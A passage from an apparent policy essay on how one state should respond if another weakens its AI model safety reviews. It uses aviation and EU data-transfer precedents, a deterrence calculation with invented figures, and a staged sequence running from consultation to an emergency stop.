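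Mexico is the only one of these cases in which the authority treated past approvals differently from future ones. The FAA's rule looks inconsistent if the concern is State A's inspectors, because a badly supervised airline is no safer on an old route than on a new one. The rule makes more sense for AI. Model M has a record of use, and a competent authority reviewed it before State A's cuts. Its successor would have neither advantage and would probably be better at hacking and biology.

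### When a penalty costs too much to use

The Commission can repeal its decision on the United States whenever it finds American data protection inadequate. The law firm Skadden thinks this unlikely, and notes that the Commission has repeatedly approved American arrangements despite objections from regulators and courts (*Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026). Withdrawal would disrupt thousands of companies, including European ones. The Commission repealed the credit-rating decisions when doing so would have little effect, but it has kept extending equivalence for the London clearing houses. Judges ended Safe Harbour and the Privacy Shield because they had to apply a legal standard and did not have to weigh the harm to trade.

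A government that expects no penalty has little reason to hold back. Let G be what State A gains from weaker reviews, L what it loses if State B imposes a penalty, and q the chance that State B will impose it. If State A considers only the money, the threat deters it when

q × L > G

The threat of a freeze on new licences can deter a state from weakening its reviews more than the threat of complete withdrawal, because the freeze is more likely to be carried out. Suppose, using invented figures, that weaker reviews save State A's developers $500 million. Complete withdrawal would cost State A $10 billion, but it would also deprive State B's hospitals of Model M, so State A puts the chance of withdrawal at 2%. The expected loss is $200 million, and State A weakens its reviews. A freeze on new licences would cost State A only $1.5 billion, but State B's hospitals would keep what they have, so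 State A might put the chance of a freeze at 40%. The expected loss is then $600 million, which is enough to deter it.

A freeze can also make withdrawal more believable. During a year without new models from State A, some of State B's hospitals would sign contracts with other suppliers, so withdrawal would hurt State B less. If State A raised its estimate of the chance of withdrawal from 2% to 6%, the expected loss would also reach $600 million.

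Smaller steps may not work. If weaker reviews were worth $2 billion to State A, it could accept losing $1.5 billion from the freeze, and State B might never go further because it could tell its voters that it had already acted. State B would also be more tempted to use an inexpensive penalty in a tariff dispute. It can reduce these risks by publishing the findings behind each step and setting a date on which it must either lift the freeze or move to withdrawal.

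The Commission may already be able to take a smaller step with the United States, since the General Court said it could limit the decision's scope. It could perhaps stop new companies from joining the framework and let the 3,700 already in it continue while it finished its assessment. EU judges can also keep an annulled decision in force for a time. State B's law should give its own courts that power, so that a successful lawsuit against recognition would not immediately cut off Model M.

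### Model M after State A weakens its reviews

If State A lets developers test their own models for biological weapons risks and cuts the team that checks incident reports, State B has to decide how to respond.

**New licences.** Model M's successor would be licensed under the weaker review, so State B should run its own tests before accepting such licences. It should waive those tests only for models whose reviews State A had finished by the date its change took effect. If State B instead announced in March that it would end the waiver in June, developers would have three months to collect lenient licences. The agreement should contain this rule from the start, so that no developer can claim to be surprised.

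State B should admit security repairs to Model M immediately and take over from State A the job of classifying all other updates. Refusing every update would leave State B's hospitals running software with known flaws, but accepting every update would let the developer avoid the freeze by gradually turning Model M into its successor.

Suppose a hospital uses Model M to help sort emergency patients, and State B recognises the licence State A gave the model. State A's original review is as reliable as when it was finished, so State B has no reason to switch the system off at once. But the licence conditions depend on officials who have since lost their jobs. State B should therefore require the developer to send it incident reports directly, and should inspect the developer's monitoring of misuse. It could also let existing customers continue while barring new ones, much as the FAA did with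 Mexican flights. If State B then withdrew recognition, it would need to give the hospital time to choose and test a replacement, but would not need to give the developer similar leeway.

If a model's weights have been published, withdrawing recognition would not reach copies that people have already downloaded, and no developer could repair or switch off the copies that companies are lawfully using. State B would have to supervise those companies itself, perhaps by making them register and maintain certain safeguards. Because nobody can reverse publication, State B should stop recognising State A's approvals to publish weights on the first day of any dispute, before it decides anything else.

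### A staged sequence

State B could write these responses into its agreement with State A as five steps.

| Step | When State B takes it | Effect | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | State A changes its law, staff or practice in a way that could let dangers through | State B sends written findings and allows at least 15 days for a reply. Model M stays on sale | The FAA's final discussions with foreign authorities |
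| Extra checks | On the same day | State B runs the tests that State A has dropped and receives incident reports directly | The FAA's closer scrutiny of Mexican flights, and EASA's own review of the 737 MAX |
| Freeze on new licences | State A has not corrected the problem within 90 days | New models need a State B licence. Model M keeps its existing customers | Mexico's Category 2 rating |
| Withdrawal | The problem remains after a year, or the extra checks find serious failures | Model M also needs a State B licence, after six months' notice and longer for hospitals | The credit-rating repeals, with a transition like the one the EU offered Switzerland |
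| Emergency stop | Evidence of imminent serious harm, at any point | The developer disables the model, or the dangerous part of it, at once | The national groundings of the 737 MAX, and the immediate-action clause in air transport agreements |

The minimum of 15 days and the limit of 90 come from the FAA's 2024 proposal, which gave the agency 90 days after notifying a country to begin final discussions. State B would have to finish its talks in that time, whereas the FAA only had to start them. Mexico's assessment and downgrade took about seven months. If State A licensed a frontier model every two months, three more could enter State B in that time, so the extra checks should begin with the consultation.

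Expiry could fit into the same sequence. If State B's recognition expired after two years without renewal, the default should be a freeze on new licences. Hospitals would keep Model M while officials finished their work, and State B would not need a last-minute extension like the one the Commission gave Britain.

State A also needs a way to regain recognition. Under the FAA's 2024 proposal, the foreign authority receives an outline for a corrective plan and uses it to list what it will fix and by when. State A could commit to rehiring its testers, and State B could then examine two or three of State A's latest reviews before lifting the freeze. Models that State A licensed during the freeze should gain recognition only after undergoing the tests that State A skipped.

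The emergency stop needs its own limits, since State A could not correct anything before it took effect. State B could send State A its reasons within days and let the order expire after 30 days unless State B published evidence for renewing it. Before recognising any licence, State B should also make sure that the developer can disable a model for one country or one use. In June 2026, Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality and had to switch off two models for everyone. If a developer could block Model M's hacking functions in State B and leave the hospital's system running, the stop would be much less disruptive, and State B's officials would hesitate less to order it.
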